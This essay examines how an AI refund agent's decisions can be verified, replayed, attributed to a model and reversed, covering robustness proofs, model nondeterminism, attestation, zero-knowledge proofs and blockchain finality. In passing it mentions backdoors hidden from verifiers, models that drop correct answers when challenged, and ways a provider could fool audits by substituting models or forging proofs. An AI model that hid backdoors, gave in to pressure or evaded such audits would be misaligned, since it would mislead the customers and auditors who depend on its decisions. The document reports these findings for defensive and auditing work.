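The definition of robustness needs a distance between inputs, and text has no natural one. "I returned the shoes" and "I never returned the shoes" differ by one word but require opposite decisions. "The parcel went back on Monday" shares almost no words with the first sentence but may mean the same thing. If the verifier measures distance by counting changed words, it will check that the first two sentences get the same decision, but not the first and third.

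One alternative is to measure distance between embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. The competition's safeNLP question set does this. Its designers took sentences from two collections, one of people asking whether they are talking to a machine and one of medical queries. They generated variants of each sentence by changing letters, changing words or rephrasing it, and computed the variants' embeddings. For each sentence, they used the smallest box containing all these embeddings as the region for verification.

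Two tools settled whether the decision was stable in each of 1,080 boxes. They proved it stable in 418 and found a counterexample in each of the other 662. The networks were tiny, with 30 numbers as input and one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

Such a proof does not cover a request whose embedding falls outside the box, which may happen when a customer phrases it in a way that the designers did not generate. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence produces, so customers could not necessarily trigger all 662 failures. The proof does not cover the language model that computes the embeddings, and that model is much larger than the network the proof covers.

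Language models also lack an agreed formal statement of what they should decide. For an image classifier, "the same label as before" is a usable requirement. A refund agent should keep its decision when a customer rephrases a request, but may have to change it when the customer supplies a receipt. No formula separates these two cases for every possible message.

### Decisions that change when someone asks again

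A language model may reverse a decision without any new facts. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) cites the FlipFlop experiment as early evidence of this problem. In that experiment, Laban and colleagues let a model complete a classification task and then challenged it with a phrase such as "Are you sure?". Across seven tasks, the ten models tested changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by 17% on average. Those models date from 2023, so the figures do not describe current ones.

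*Who Flips?* (2026) tests seven newer models with arguments instead of mere doubt. First, a model argues for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Then the same model or a different one answers the question in a fresh session and, if it answers correctly, sees the argument. The questions come from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge on which strong models make few mistakes, so the experiment can distinguish whether a model knows an answer from whether it keeps that answer when challenged. The experiment compares arguments by length, stated source, the model that wrote them and subject.

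Because the argument in this test always supports a wrong answer, every changed answer is an error. In a shop, changing the answer may be correct because a customer who objects may be right. The test also leaves out social pressure, such as insistence or flattery, so it isolates the effect of the argument.

*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models also changed their stated opinions after reading opposing arguments, both in a single message and over several turns. On a few subjects, such as pornography and the teaching of religion in schools, their answers hardly changed. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) points out that high accuracy on single questions does not guarantee stability over a conversation.

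*Time-To-Inconsistency* measures how long a model lasts in a hostile conversation before its first wrong answer. It uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study the time until a relapse. The length of the conversation matters even if each challenge rarely works. If a customer had a 10% chance of reversing a refusal with each message, and the attempts were independent, at least one of five messages would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

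This affects executed decisions because a refused customer can keep asking, and a single approval sends the money. The shop can reduce the risk by committing refusals as well as approvals, and by reopening a case only when a new fact arrives from a source such as the warehouse. The model's instability then matters less because the customer cannot get a new decision just by asking again.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

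Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than small changes to an input. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues argue that advanced AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Under their proposal, developers of systems above some level of risk or capability would have to show that those systems are safe, with evidence that justifies high confidence.

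The design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. The proof for a braking car fails if the road is wetter than the model assumes, and a road is simple compared with a society. The verifier cannot remove this uncertainty. If harm has a probability of at most one in a million when the model is right, and the model has a 1% chance of being wrong in some way that matters, then the overall bound is

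P(harm) ≤ 0.000001 + 0.01

and almost all of it comes from the model.

The specification itself may also be wrong. Experts wrote IronRSL's in only 85 lines, yet it allowed a request to execute twice. "Cause no serious harm" is far harder to formalise than the behaviour of a replicated server. A capable system that searches for plans satisfying the specification may also find one that the specification's writers would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

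Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a range of conditions, such as any braking deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s², without having to predict everything. A proof then holds for the whole range. A monitor can compare observations with the model and hand control to a simple backup when the two don't match. Developers can also start with narrow tasks, where engineers already know the relevant physics and can state what must not happen. AI can now reduce the labour by writing much of the proof, as Murray's work shows.

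However, wide ranges can make a system overly cautious. The car travelling at 20 m/s in the example has to brake 10 metres earlier every time to allow for the wet road. If the range has to include everything a dishonest customer might do, a refund agent may be provably safe only if it refuses every request.

Small systems with all three parts now exist. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, and the 2026 verification competition included examples from control engineering. In one set, a neural network steers a simulated drone, and the verifier has to check whether the drone settles into a stable position from any state in a given region. Two tools answered all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. In another set, a neural network called a safety certificate marks the states in which a controlled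 system is safe and will stay safe. The verifier has to check whether the certificate is correct for every state within fixed limits, on control tasks with two to six variables. Three tools answered all 12 questions, and half of the certificates failed.

The drone example also illustrates the critics' point, because its world model is a small neural network that approximates the physics of flight. The 68 proofs are about this model, and they apply to a real drone only as far as the model is accurate. An engineer can at least measure the error by flying the drone and comparing its path with the prediction. For refunds, the corresponding model would have to predict which customers are lying about a return, and the shop often never learns who lied.

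## Can one show which model made a decision, and obtain the same decision again?

A language model can give different answers to the same request. If an auditor doubts the refund for order 42 and gives the same model the request again, a different answer does not prove that anyone has changed anything. The auditor also needs to know which model made the original decision, and a model name in the shop's log does not prove that.

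### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule uses these scores to choose the next token. In most services, this choice is partly random. Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness, so the rule always chooses the token with the highest score, and the same prompt should always give the same text.

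In practice it often doesn't, because of the same order-dependent rounding that Szász and colleagues used to hide backdoors from neural network verifiers. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so around 10⁸ the format can represent only multiples of 8. Adding 1 to 10⁸ gives 10⁸ again, and therefore

- (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0
- (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Language models commonly use bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078, but starting with 1 and adding them one at a time gives 1, because each sum rounds back down.

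The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes requests from many people together in a batch, and its software divides the additions among the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) according to the batch's size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, two cores share it and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, there is enough work to occupy the cores without splitting rows, so one core adds the whole row from left to right. For the single-precision numbers 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1, the first method gives 0 and the second gives 1, while the exact answer is 2.

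*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which a GPU repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times with identical results. This is evidence against the common explanation that a model's answers vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives the same set of answers. But the customer with order 42 cannot control what other people send at that moment, so the same request may get a different answer.

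These tiny differences matter only when two tokens have almost the same score. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model ranked "know" above "have" in one run, by 49.75% to 43.91%, but in another it ranked "have" higher, by 46.65% to 46.64%. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one changed token affects everything after it.

### How often answers differ

Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

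In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, first one at a time and then in batches. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch most of them differed again almost immediately.

Yuan and colleagues compared 12 set-ups with different GPU types, numbers of GPUs and batch sizes. When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran in bfloat16, more than 90% of its answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged between set-ups. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. That test has only 30 problems, so each changed result moves the score by 3.3 points.

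In 32-bit arithmetic, only 2.2% of the answers diverged, but memory use and running time doubled. A compromise called LayerCast stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full 32-bit operation, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. Higher precision makes rounding less likely to reverse a close choice, but it does not fix the order of the additions, so it does not guarantee the same answer.

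Changing the numerical precision can change the output. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) presents a correction that narrows the gap between precisions and adds less than 4% delay in small batches, but it does not guarantee identical text.

A one-word refund decision will rarely change on a rerun unless the model's top two answers are almost equally likely. An agent that reasons for thousands of tokens before deciding has many more chances to diverge from the original run.

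### Making a model repeat itself

The direct remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Generating 1,000 short answers with an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds with the fixed order, instead of 26.

The slowdown can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues found that this method, called batch invariance, reduced the output of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, by up to 74%. It can also slow down requests from customers who don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second for 11 simultaneous requests on SGLang, a similar program. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

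LLM-42, the system by Gond and colleagues, lets the model generate text at full speed and then recomputes each stretch in a batch of fixed size. If a token differs, the system discards the text from that point and continues from the last matching token. Users receive only checked tokens. More than half of the requests needed no correction.

CoRun processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to 256 entries with dummies so that the batch size never changes. On three large models it was 15% to 324% faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. It suits busy servers, because with a single active request almost all the computation goes to dummy entries. Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument that the output is repeatable, but they tested only 32 prompts per model, with up to eight tokens per answer.

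*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal formally. Two requests with the same prompt, initial sampler state, model and configuration must produce identical logits and tokens at every position both runs reach. This is a safety property, so it doesn't require the server to answer at all.

Existing products do not meet this standard. Qin and colleagues tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang in two configurations each. Three of the four configurations passed every test on Llama 3.1, but all four produced mismatches on Gemma 3 when the batch changed, when the server split the prompt differently, and when it reused stored results from an earlier request. A mismatch in the logits does not always change the chosen token.

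Their own server, Vosti, has machine-checked proofs and passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than ordinary servers. The proofs hold only if the compiler and GPU work as expected. They cover a single GPU and do not guarantee the same answer on other hardware or after a software update.

### Identifying the model and keeping what a replay needs

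The shop can commit to a model by hashing its weights, the numbers that training produced, just as it commits to a log line. The hash is 32 bytes long, even for an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up about 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. If the entry for order 42 contains this hash, the shop cannot later present a retrained model as the one that approved the refund.

A hash identifies a particular file, unlike a product name, which may cover several. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that run the open model Kimi K2. Some of these companies' versions reached only 61% to 72% similarity with a reference version in how they called tools.

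The weights alone do not determine the output. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, recommend that a registry also record the tokenizer, the rule for choosing tokens and the version of the software. To replay an agent's decision, the shop needs to keep:

- the full prompt, including any hidden instructions
- the sampling settings and the random seed
- the code, numerical format, GPU type and number of GPUs
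- every result that the agent received from its tools
- the weights themselves

A replay must read the recorded tool results instead of calling the tools again, because the order's status may have changed and a real call to the payment provider could issue a second refund. Rhodes and Kang's certificates for executions also rely on recorded inputs.

The weights are the hardest item to keep if another company owns the model. If the provider deletes a retired model, the shop can still use a hash to recognise the right file, but it cannot restore the weights from the hash and so has no model to run.

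The hash also does not show that the model ran, because the shop could log the hash of an expensive model and send the request to a cheaper one. To rule this out, an auditor can rerun the model, rely on special hardware or demand a mathematical proof.

### Rerunning the model within a tolerance

An exact comparison would reject many honest answers, so practical checks allow for rounding. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, uses the fact that random sampling is repeatable if both sides know the seed. For each token i, the software adds a random number g_i, multiplied by the temperature T, to the logit ℓ_i:

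z_i = ℓ_i + T · g_i

The token with the highest total wins. The auditor feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, recomputes the totals and measures how far the recorded token t falls short of the winner:

δ = max_i z_i − z_t

Suppose the auditor computes totals of 5.30 for "refund" and 5.29 for "reject", but the log has "reject". Rounding could explain the shortfall of 0.01. If the total for "reject" were only 2.10, the shortfall would be 3.20, and the auditor would suspect a different model or an altered record.

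More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, which included Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 30 billion. After 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly detect a provider that had compressed the weights to 4 bits. The method adds no overhead for the provider. The auditor must run the tokens through the full model, but can process them all at once, which is often three to five times as fast as generating them.

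*TOPLOC* (2025) describes an alternative in which the provider records a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes training a model on strangers' computers, used TOPLOC for random spot checks with penalties. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

The TOPLOC study reports that its fingerprints detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, but Karvonen and colleagues found that the method misses small changes such as compressed weights. They also point out that a fingerprint shows that a text and a set of internal values belong together, but not that the model chose the text. The shop could therefore write the approval itself and still obtain a valid fingerprint. Token-DiFR does check whether the model chose the text, provided that the shop cannot pick the seed after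 seeing which text it produces.

The tolerance is a serious weakness for a single refund, because with totals of 5.30 and 5.29 the auditor has to accept either answer. These methods are better at catching a provider that regularly runs a cheaper model, because the evidence accumulates over hundreds of tokens. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which sends disguised test requests to a service and compares statistics over many answers, is also better at catching regular substitution than at checking a single decision.

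The auditor must also have the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model never have these, so they would have to trust an auditor to whom the provider gives access. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, mentions a statistical test that customers can run alone, but even this test needs reference weights to confirm a model's identity.

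### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine and its administrator. When the program starts, the hardware hashes its code and signs the hash with a key that belongs to the chip, which produces a signed statement called an attestation. The program can add hashes of the weights, the prompt and the output to it. An auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

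Attestation concerns the original run, so it works even if nobody can repeat the answer. It also slows the model only slightly. In 2024, Zhu and colleagues measured the slowdown on Nvidia's H100 GPU at less than 7% for most requests and almost nothing for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

The auditor still has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the hardware's resistance to leaks. In autumn 2025, academic teams published three physical attacks on the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The attacks showed that someone with physical access to the server could defeat the protection with inexpensive equipment. In WireTap and TEE.fail, the researchers obtained keys that sign attestations, so they could produce a valid-looking attestation for a program that had never run under protection. TEE.fail also undermined attestation for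 Nvidia GPUs, which relies partly on the main processor.

Intel and AMD replied that their designs are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. That answer doesn't help an auditor who suspects the operator, because the operator has the server in its own building, though it may satisfy a shop that worries about remote intruders. Chip makers can revoke keys they know to be stolen. Stronger memory encryption could remove the underlying weakness, but it would require new hardware and reduce speed somewhat. Until then, an auditor can insist that the server be in a data centre that the shop does not control.

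### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor check a computation without repeating it or seeing the secret data it uses. The provider commits to the weights, expresses the model as a system of equations and proves that the output satisfies them.

Random checks let the auditor verify a computation faster than by recomputing everything. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that their product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last number should be 50. The auditor picks a random vector r, such as (1, 1), and compares C·r with A·(B·r). The results are (41, 94) and (41, 93), so the claim is false. For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B. Proof systems apply related checks to committed values that the auditor never sees.

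The provider must commit to C before it learns r. If r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), and the error goes unnoticed.

Generating these proofs still takes a lot of computation. The 2024 system zkLLM proves a complete pass through a model. Lim and Yong's Sampled Layerwise Proofs and Song's FlashProve-Next prove only random samples of the model's computation.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to generate |
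|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One complete pass | 803 seconds, plus 986 for commitments |
| Sampled Layerwise Proofs | Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 5 of 163 parts | 1,259 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | A random sample of steps | 450 seconds |

Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that zkLLM would need about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, assuming a separate proof for each token. Lim and Yong found that proving time depends mainly on the number of weights. When they doubled the text from 8 to 16 tokens on a small model, proving time rose only from 94.8 to 99.0 seconds. One proof for a whole finished answer should therefore take far less than 18 days.

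In Lim and Yong's scheme, the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model commits to the values at the boundaries of all 163 parts, then proves the first, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. If one of the other 161 parts is false, the chance that it is among the three is about 1.9%. An auditor would need 37 independent audits of the same fault for an even chance of finding it. The auditor can check the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. A shop could easily hold a refund for the 21 minutes that the proof takes, but a 1.9% chance of detection is little protection for a single payment.

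The proof also applies to a version of the model that calculates with integers, which chose the same next token as the floating-point original about 85% of the time in Lim and Yong's tests. A valid proof may therefore describe a different answer from the one the customer received. The prototype does not hide the weights either, so it is not yet a zero-knowledge system.

Song's system proves statements about the floating-point values that the server actually produced, within a tolerance for rounding. At its default setting, it still accepts a response if the provider skipped just under half of the computation or replaced just under half of the tokens. This setting is enough to catch a provider that switches to a cheaper model, but the provider could still replace the token that turns a rejection into a refund. Lowering both limits to 10% makes a proof require about 6.6 times the computing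 resources. Song is an independent researcher and has not yet shown that the version in the table keeps the weights hidden.

### False proofs and their repairs

In most systems, the provider derives the random challenge by hashing everything it has committed to, instead of waiting for an auditor to choose it. This method, called the Fiat–Shamir transformation, lets anyone check the proof later. Researchers usually argue that it is secure by treating the hash function's outputs as if they were perfectly random.

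In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this argument can fail for a standard kind of proof system that uses the GKR protocol. For any choice of hash function, they could construct a program for which the system accepts a false proof. They could also rewrite an existing program so that it behaved exactly as before but allowed a false proof of its output. This matters for language models because Lim and Yong's system, among others, uses GKR-style checks.

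The result leaves the hash functions themselves unbroken, and its practical form requires the attacker to design the program. An auditor can therefore reduce the risk by deriving the equations from a published description of the model instead of accepting the provider's version, though this is harder if the provider keeps the model's structure secret. Developers can also choose a hash function that is too complex for the program being proved to compute. Arnon and Yogev have proposed a modified transformation to resist such attacks. The auditor can avoid the problem altogether by supplying a fresh challenge, but other people then have to trust that the auditor chose it fairly.

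A simpler weakness of sampling is that if the provider derives the sample from its own commitments, it can keep trying new commitments until the sample misses the false part. Each attempt took Lim and Yong 12.5 milliseconds on GPT-2, a small model. To prevent this, they propose registering one set of commitments per request and only then obtaining the challenge that determines the sample from an outside source.

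Even with a sound proof system, the equations must match the model and the auditor must have the right commitment to the weights. Some systems also need secret numbers at set-up, which everyone must then destroy because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. A valid proof also does not show that the original run took place as described, because a provider could perform a correct computation afterwards.

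### When nobody can reproduce the decision

Auditors will be unable to repeat many decisions because the weights are gone, the hardware has changed or the provider refuses to help. The recorded output can still be valid evidence. If the shop signed the entry for order 42 and a witness stored its hash, the auditor can establish that the shop recorded an approval of 240 euros before a certain time and named a particular model as its source. A manager's signed approval is also evidence, even if she would decide differently today.

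This record can be correct even if a replay ends in "reject". If the model is still available, the auditor can learn more from many replays under varying load than from one. If 8 out of 1,000 replays end in an approval, the recorded approval was unusual but possible, like the 8 answers that gave Feynman's birthplace as "New York City". If none of 1,000 independent replays ends in an approval, the chance of an approval is probably below 0.3%, and the auditor has good reason to check whether the prompt was altered or another model was used.

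The shop can also make part of the decision fully repeatable. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design for high-risk actions, a fixed policy decides from signed facts, and anyone with the record can evaluate the policy again. For order 42, an auditor could recheck the return date and the amount without running the model.

None of these methods shows that a decision was correct. Qin and colleagues note that a server that always returns zeros is deterministic. Similarly, a refund agent may have approved a refund for a customer who never returned the goods, even if its model is attested, its proof is valid and a replay reproduces the mistaken decision exactly.

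## Who can still reverse a final decision, and when should they be able to?

Whether a payment is final depends on who could reverse it and what stops them. If the shop refunded 240 euros for order 42 but the customer never returned the goods, the payment provider, the customer's bank or a court may be able to get the money back. If the shop paid on a blockchain, it would have to persuade the people who run the chain to reverse the payment.

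### Bitcoin and the odds of a reversal

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy, which groups transactions into blocks and links them in a hash chain. Anyone can join Bitcoin, so it has no fixed set of servers whose majority could commit a decision. Instead, computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle, and the network follows the chain that took the most computing work.

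Suppose the shop pays the refund in bitcoin, then secretly builds a competing chain in which the same coins go back to the shop. If the secret chain overtakes the public one, the network adopts it and the refund disappears.

In *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto (2008) calculated the probability that an attacker who is z blocks behind the honest miners eventually catches up. If the attacker finds the next block with probability q and the honest miners find it with probability p = 1 − q, the attacker catches up with probability (q/p)^z when q is smaller than p. For an attacker with 10% of the computing power who is six blocks behind, the probability is (1/9)⁶, or about two in a million.

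The real risk is higher because the attacker also mines while the six public blocks are appearing. Nakamoto modelled the number of blocks found in that time, k, as a Poisson variable with mean λ = zq/p, here 0.67, and averaged over all values of k:

P = 1 − Σ (λᵏe^(−λ)/k!) · (1 − (q/p)^(z−k)), summed from k = 0 to z

The result is 0.0002428, or about one in 4,100. Each further block divides it by nearly four.

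The estimate assumes that the attacker starts only after making the payment and that the six public blocks took exactly the average time. Allowing for random block times raises the probability to about 0.0006. A calculator from Bitcoin Optech, a technical publication, lets the recipient enter how long the blocks took, since slow blocks give the attacker more time. The most important assumption is the attacker's share of the computing power. An attacker with 30% has about a 16% chance of reversing a payment six blocks deep, and one with half or more will eventually succeed.

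### Casper and the price of a reversal

*Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget* (Buterin and Griffith, 2017) proposed a different kind of finality for Ethereum, another large blockchain. Validators lock up deposits and vote on checkpoints, originally every hundredth block. Each vote links a source checkpoint to a later target. If validators with at least two thirds of the deposits vote for the same link and its source is already justified, the target becomes justified. A justified checkpoint becomes final when a link from it to the next checkpoint receives the same two-thirds support.

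Validators must follow two rules:

- Never cast two votes for targets at the same height.
- Never cast a vote that spans another of your own votes, for example one from height 4 to 7 and one from height 5 to 6.

Voters sign their votes, so two conflicting votes from the same voter prove a violation. Anyone can submit this proof, and the offender then loses their whole deposit, a penalty called slashing.

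Suppose checkpoint A is final at height 5, with its justified successor at height 6, and a conflicting checkpoint B is final at height 9 on another branch. Any two groups of validators that each hold two thirds of the deposits have members in common, who hold at least one third. If B's branch has a justified checkpoint at height 5 or 6, these shared validators voted for two targets at the same height. If it has neither, some link on that branch must skip both heights, for example from 4 to 7, and the validators who voted for both that link and the link from 5 to 6 broke the second rule. In either case, the protocol can punish validators holding at least a third of the deposits.

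This property, called accountable safety, allows a reversal but makes it expensive. If the deposits were worth 30 billion euros, finalizing two conflicting checkpoints would expose at least 10 billion euros to slashing.

In *Verification of Casper in the Coq Proof Assistant* (2018), Palmskog, Gligoric and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof of this theorem for a fixed set of validators. They built on an earlier Isabelle/HOL proof that the 2017 version of Isabelle could no longer check. They also proved that validators can always finalise new checkpoints if two thirds of them behave well, but found that this needs a condition Casper's designers had removed from the slashing rules.

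*Formally Verifying Finality in Gasper* (Alturki, Li and Park, 2020) extended the proof to changing sets of validators in Gasper, the protocol Ethereum later adopted. Validators who break the rules may leave before anyone can punish them, so the guaranteed penalty can be less than a third. A separate theorem gives a lower bound on the penalty that depends on how quickly validators may join and leave.

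### When the price falls

Palmskog and colleagues point out that a validator who breaks a rule loses money only if someone gets the evidence into the chain while the deposit is still locked. Buterin and Griffith suggested locking deposits for about four months after a validator leaves. Once the deposits are released, a group that used to control two thirds of them could use its old keys to finalise a different history without losing money. Users protect themselves by never abandoning a checkpoint they have seen finalised, which requires them to connect every month or two.

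A long network failure creates another exception. If more than a third of the validators stop voting, Casper gradually drains their deposits until the remaining validators hold two thirds of the total deposits. But if the network splits in half, each half treats the other as absent, and eventually both can finalise their own chain without anyone breaking a rule. According to *Incentives in Ethereum's Hybrid Casper Protocol* (2019), a long split can reduce the total penalty for validators who vote on both sides to 20% of their original deposits.

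For attacks that the protocol cannot handle, Buterin and Griffith rely on people. Honest validators would start a competing chain, and users would choose between the two. Ethereum's users had faced such a choice a year earlier.

### Ethereum after The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out transactions automatically. bad.technology's *The DAO Hack* reports that it raised 12.7 million ether, then worth about $150 million. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the contract to withdraw 3.6 million ether, worth about $60 million. The contract's rules kept the ether locked for several weeks, which gave the community time to respond.

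The Ethereum Foundation (2016) first released software that let a majority of miners freeze the funds without reversing any transaction. Developers abandoned this plan after researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. The alternative was a hard fork, a change to the software that splits the chain unless everyone adopts it.

In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Foundation, "No decision is the right one". He announced that a poll called Carbonvote, which counted each ether as one vote, would determine the default setting in Geth, a widely used Ethereum program. An account on OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, reports 3.96 million votes for the fork and 0.57 million against. About 5% of all ether took part. The poll was not binding, because operators could change the setting.

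On 20 July, block 1,920,000 moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 DAO tokens for one ether. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that roughly 85% of miners were on the new chain. The others continued the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the money. Buterin also warned that someone could copy a payment from one chain and execute it again on the other.

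As *EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) explains, the fork was an "irregular state change" that transferred balances and left the protocol unchanged. The theft is still in the ledger, followed by a transfer that reversed its effect without the account holders' signatures. Fortune's (2016) description of the fork as a "full rollback" that rewrote the ledger is therefore misleading.

Opponents argued that Ethereum had promised an immutable ledger and broke that promise to rescue investors in a badly written contract. Supporters feared that a malicious owner of about 15% of all ether could endanger Ethereum's planned move to voting by deposit, and that regulators would intervene if the community did nothing. The DAO held that 15% in total, and the attacker had taken about 4%, though others could have used the same flaw to take more.

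### Sui and the Cetus theft

On 22 May 2025 an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in the code of Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, and took about 220 million dollars. About 60 million had already gone to Ethereum when Sui's validators began ignoring transactions from the attacker's two addresses, which froze the remaining 162 million or so. A Sui transaction needs signatures from validators with more than two thirds of the stake, so validators with just over a third can freeze any account by refusing to sign.

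The freeze came before any vote, but recovering the money required one. Validators voted in proportion to their stake on a software upgrade that would allow two specific transfers without the attacker's signature. The Sui Foundation did not vote its stake. By 29 May, validators with 90.9% of the stake had voted in favour, and the money went to an account controlled jointly by Cetus, the Foundation and the security company OtterSec.

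Supporters pointed out that the upgrade affected only two addresses, that the vote was public and that the victims would get their money back. Critics replied that if the network's roughly one hundred validators can empty a thief's account, they can also empty anyone else's. Both claims are true. The vote limited what the validators did in this case, but they still have the power to empty other accounts.

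### Flow's abandoned rollback

On 27 December 2025 an attacker used a flaw in the Flow blockchain to create counterfeit tokens and moved about 3.9 million dollars to other networks. Validators halted the chain. The Flow Foundation then proposed restoring it to a point before the attack, which would have erased about six hours of everyone's transactions and forced users to resubmit legitimate payments.

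A rollback would have removed all the counterfeit tokens, but it would not have changed records outside Flow. Suppose Anna moved 1,000 dollars from Flow to Ethereum during those six hours, and Ben moved 1,000 dollars the other way. After a rollback, Anna would have the money on both chains and Ben would have it on neither. Alex Smirnov, a co-founder of deBridge, which transfers assets between chains, objected that nobody had consulted his company and that the rollback could do more damage than the theft. He urged validators to stop work until there was a plan for the people affected.

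Within days, the Foundation dropped the rollback. Instead, it restricted the accounts that had received counterfeit tokens and arranged to destroy those tokens. This took more work than restoring an old copy, but it preserved the legitimate transactions.

### The case for finality

People who defend finality argue that recipients rely on completed decisions. A customer who receives a refund may spend it, and a seller who receives a payment may ship the goods. If someone later reverses either transfer, the loss falls on a person who did nothing wrong. Recipients who expect this will wait longer before acting, charge more or refuse to deal with strangers.

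They also argue that the power to reverse attracts people who want to use it. Once validators return stolen money, other victims will ask for the same, and governments may order validators to confiscate lawful payments. A firm rule against reversal protects validators from this pressure, because nobody gains by lobbying or threatening them.

Settlement is the point at which banks' obligations to each other are discharged, and the law governing it gives high priority to reliance on completed payments. In 1974 German regulators closed Herstatt Bank after it had received German marks in currency trades but before it had paid out the dollars. Some countries also backdated a bankruptcy to midnight, which could undo payments made earlier that day. The EU's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 ended such backdating for the payment systems it covers. A transfer order that enters a covered system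 before insolvency proceedings open remains binding, and participants cannot revoke it after the point set by the system's rules.

The recipient of a legally final payment may still have to return the money. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pay interest on a loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent the lenders nearly 900 million dollars. Some lenders kept about 500 million because Revlon owed them the money. In 2021 a federal judge ruled for these lenders, partly because recipients need to be able to treat payments as final. An appeals court overturned the ruling in 2022 because the loan was not yet due and the lenders had reason to suspect a mistake. The original transfers stood, but the lenders had to pay the money back.

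### The case for reversal

Supporters of reversal object that finality protects whoever acted first, including thieves. The DAO's investors had agreed to a contract, they argue, but not to a flaw in it that none of them knew about. A thief's reliance on the outcome does not deserve protection, and refusing to reverse a theft is also a decision about who bears the loss.

On one view, appeal is a normal part of any fair procedure. Courts correct their own judgments, and banks refund unauthorised payments. An automated system needs an appeal process more than a human official does, because it can repeat one error in thousands of cases before anyone notices.

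European law adopts part of this view. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain significant decisions made without human involvement. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that people keep this right even after a smart contract has executed the decision, whatever the chain records. For high-risk AI, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers be able to override or reverse a system's output.

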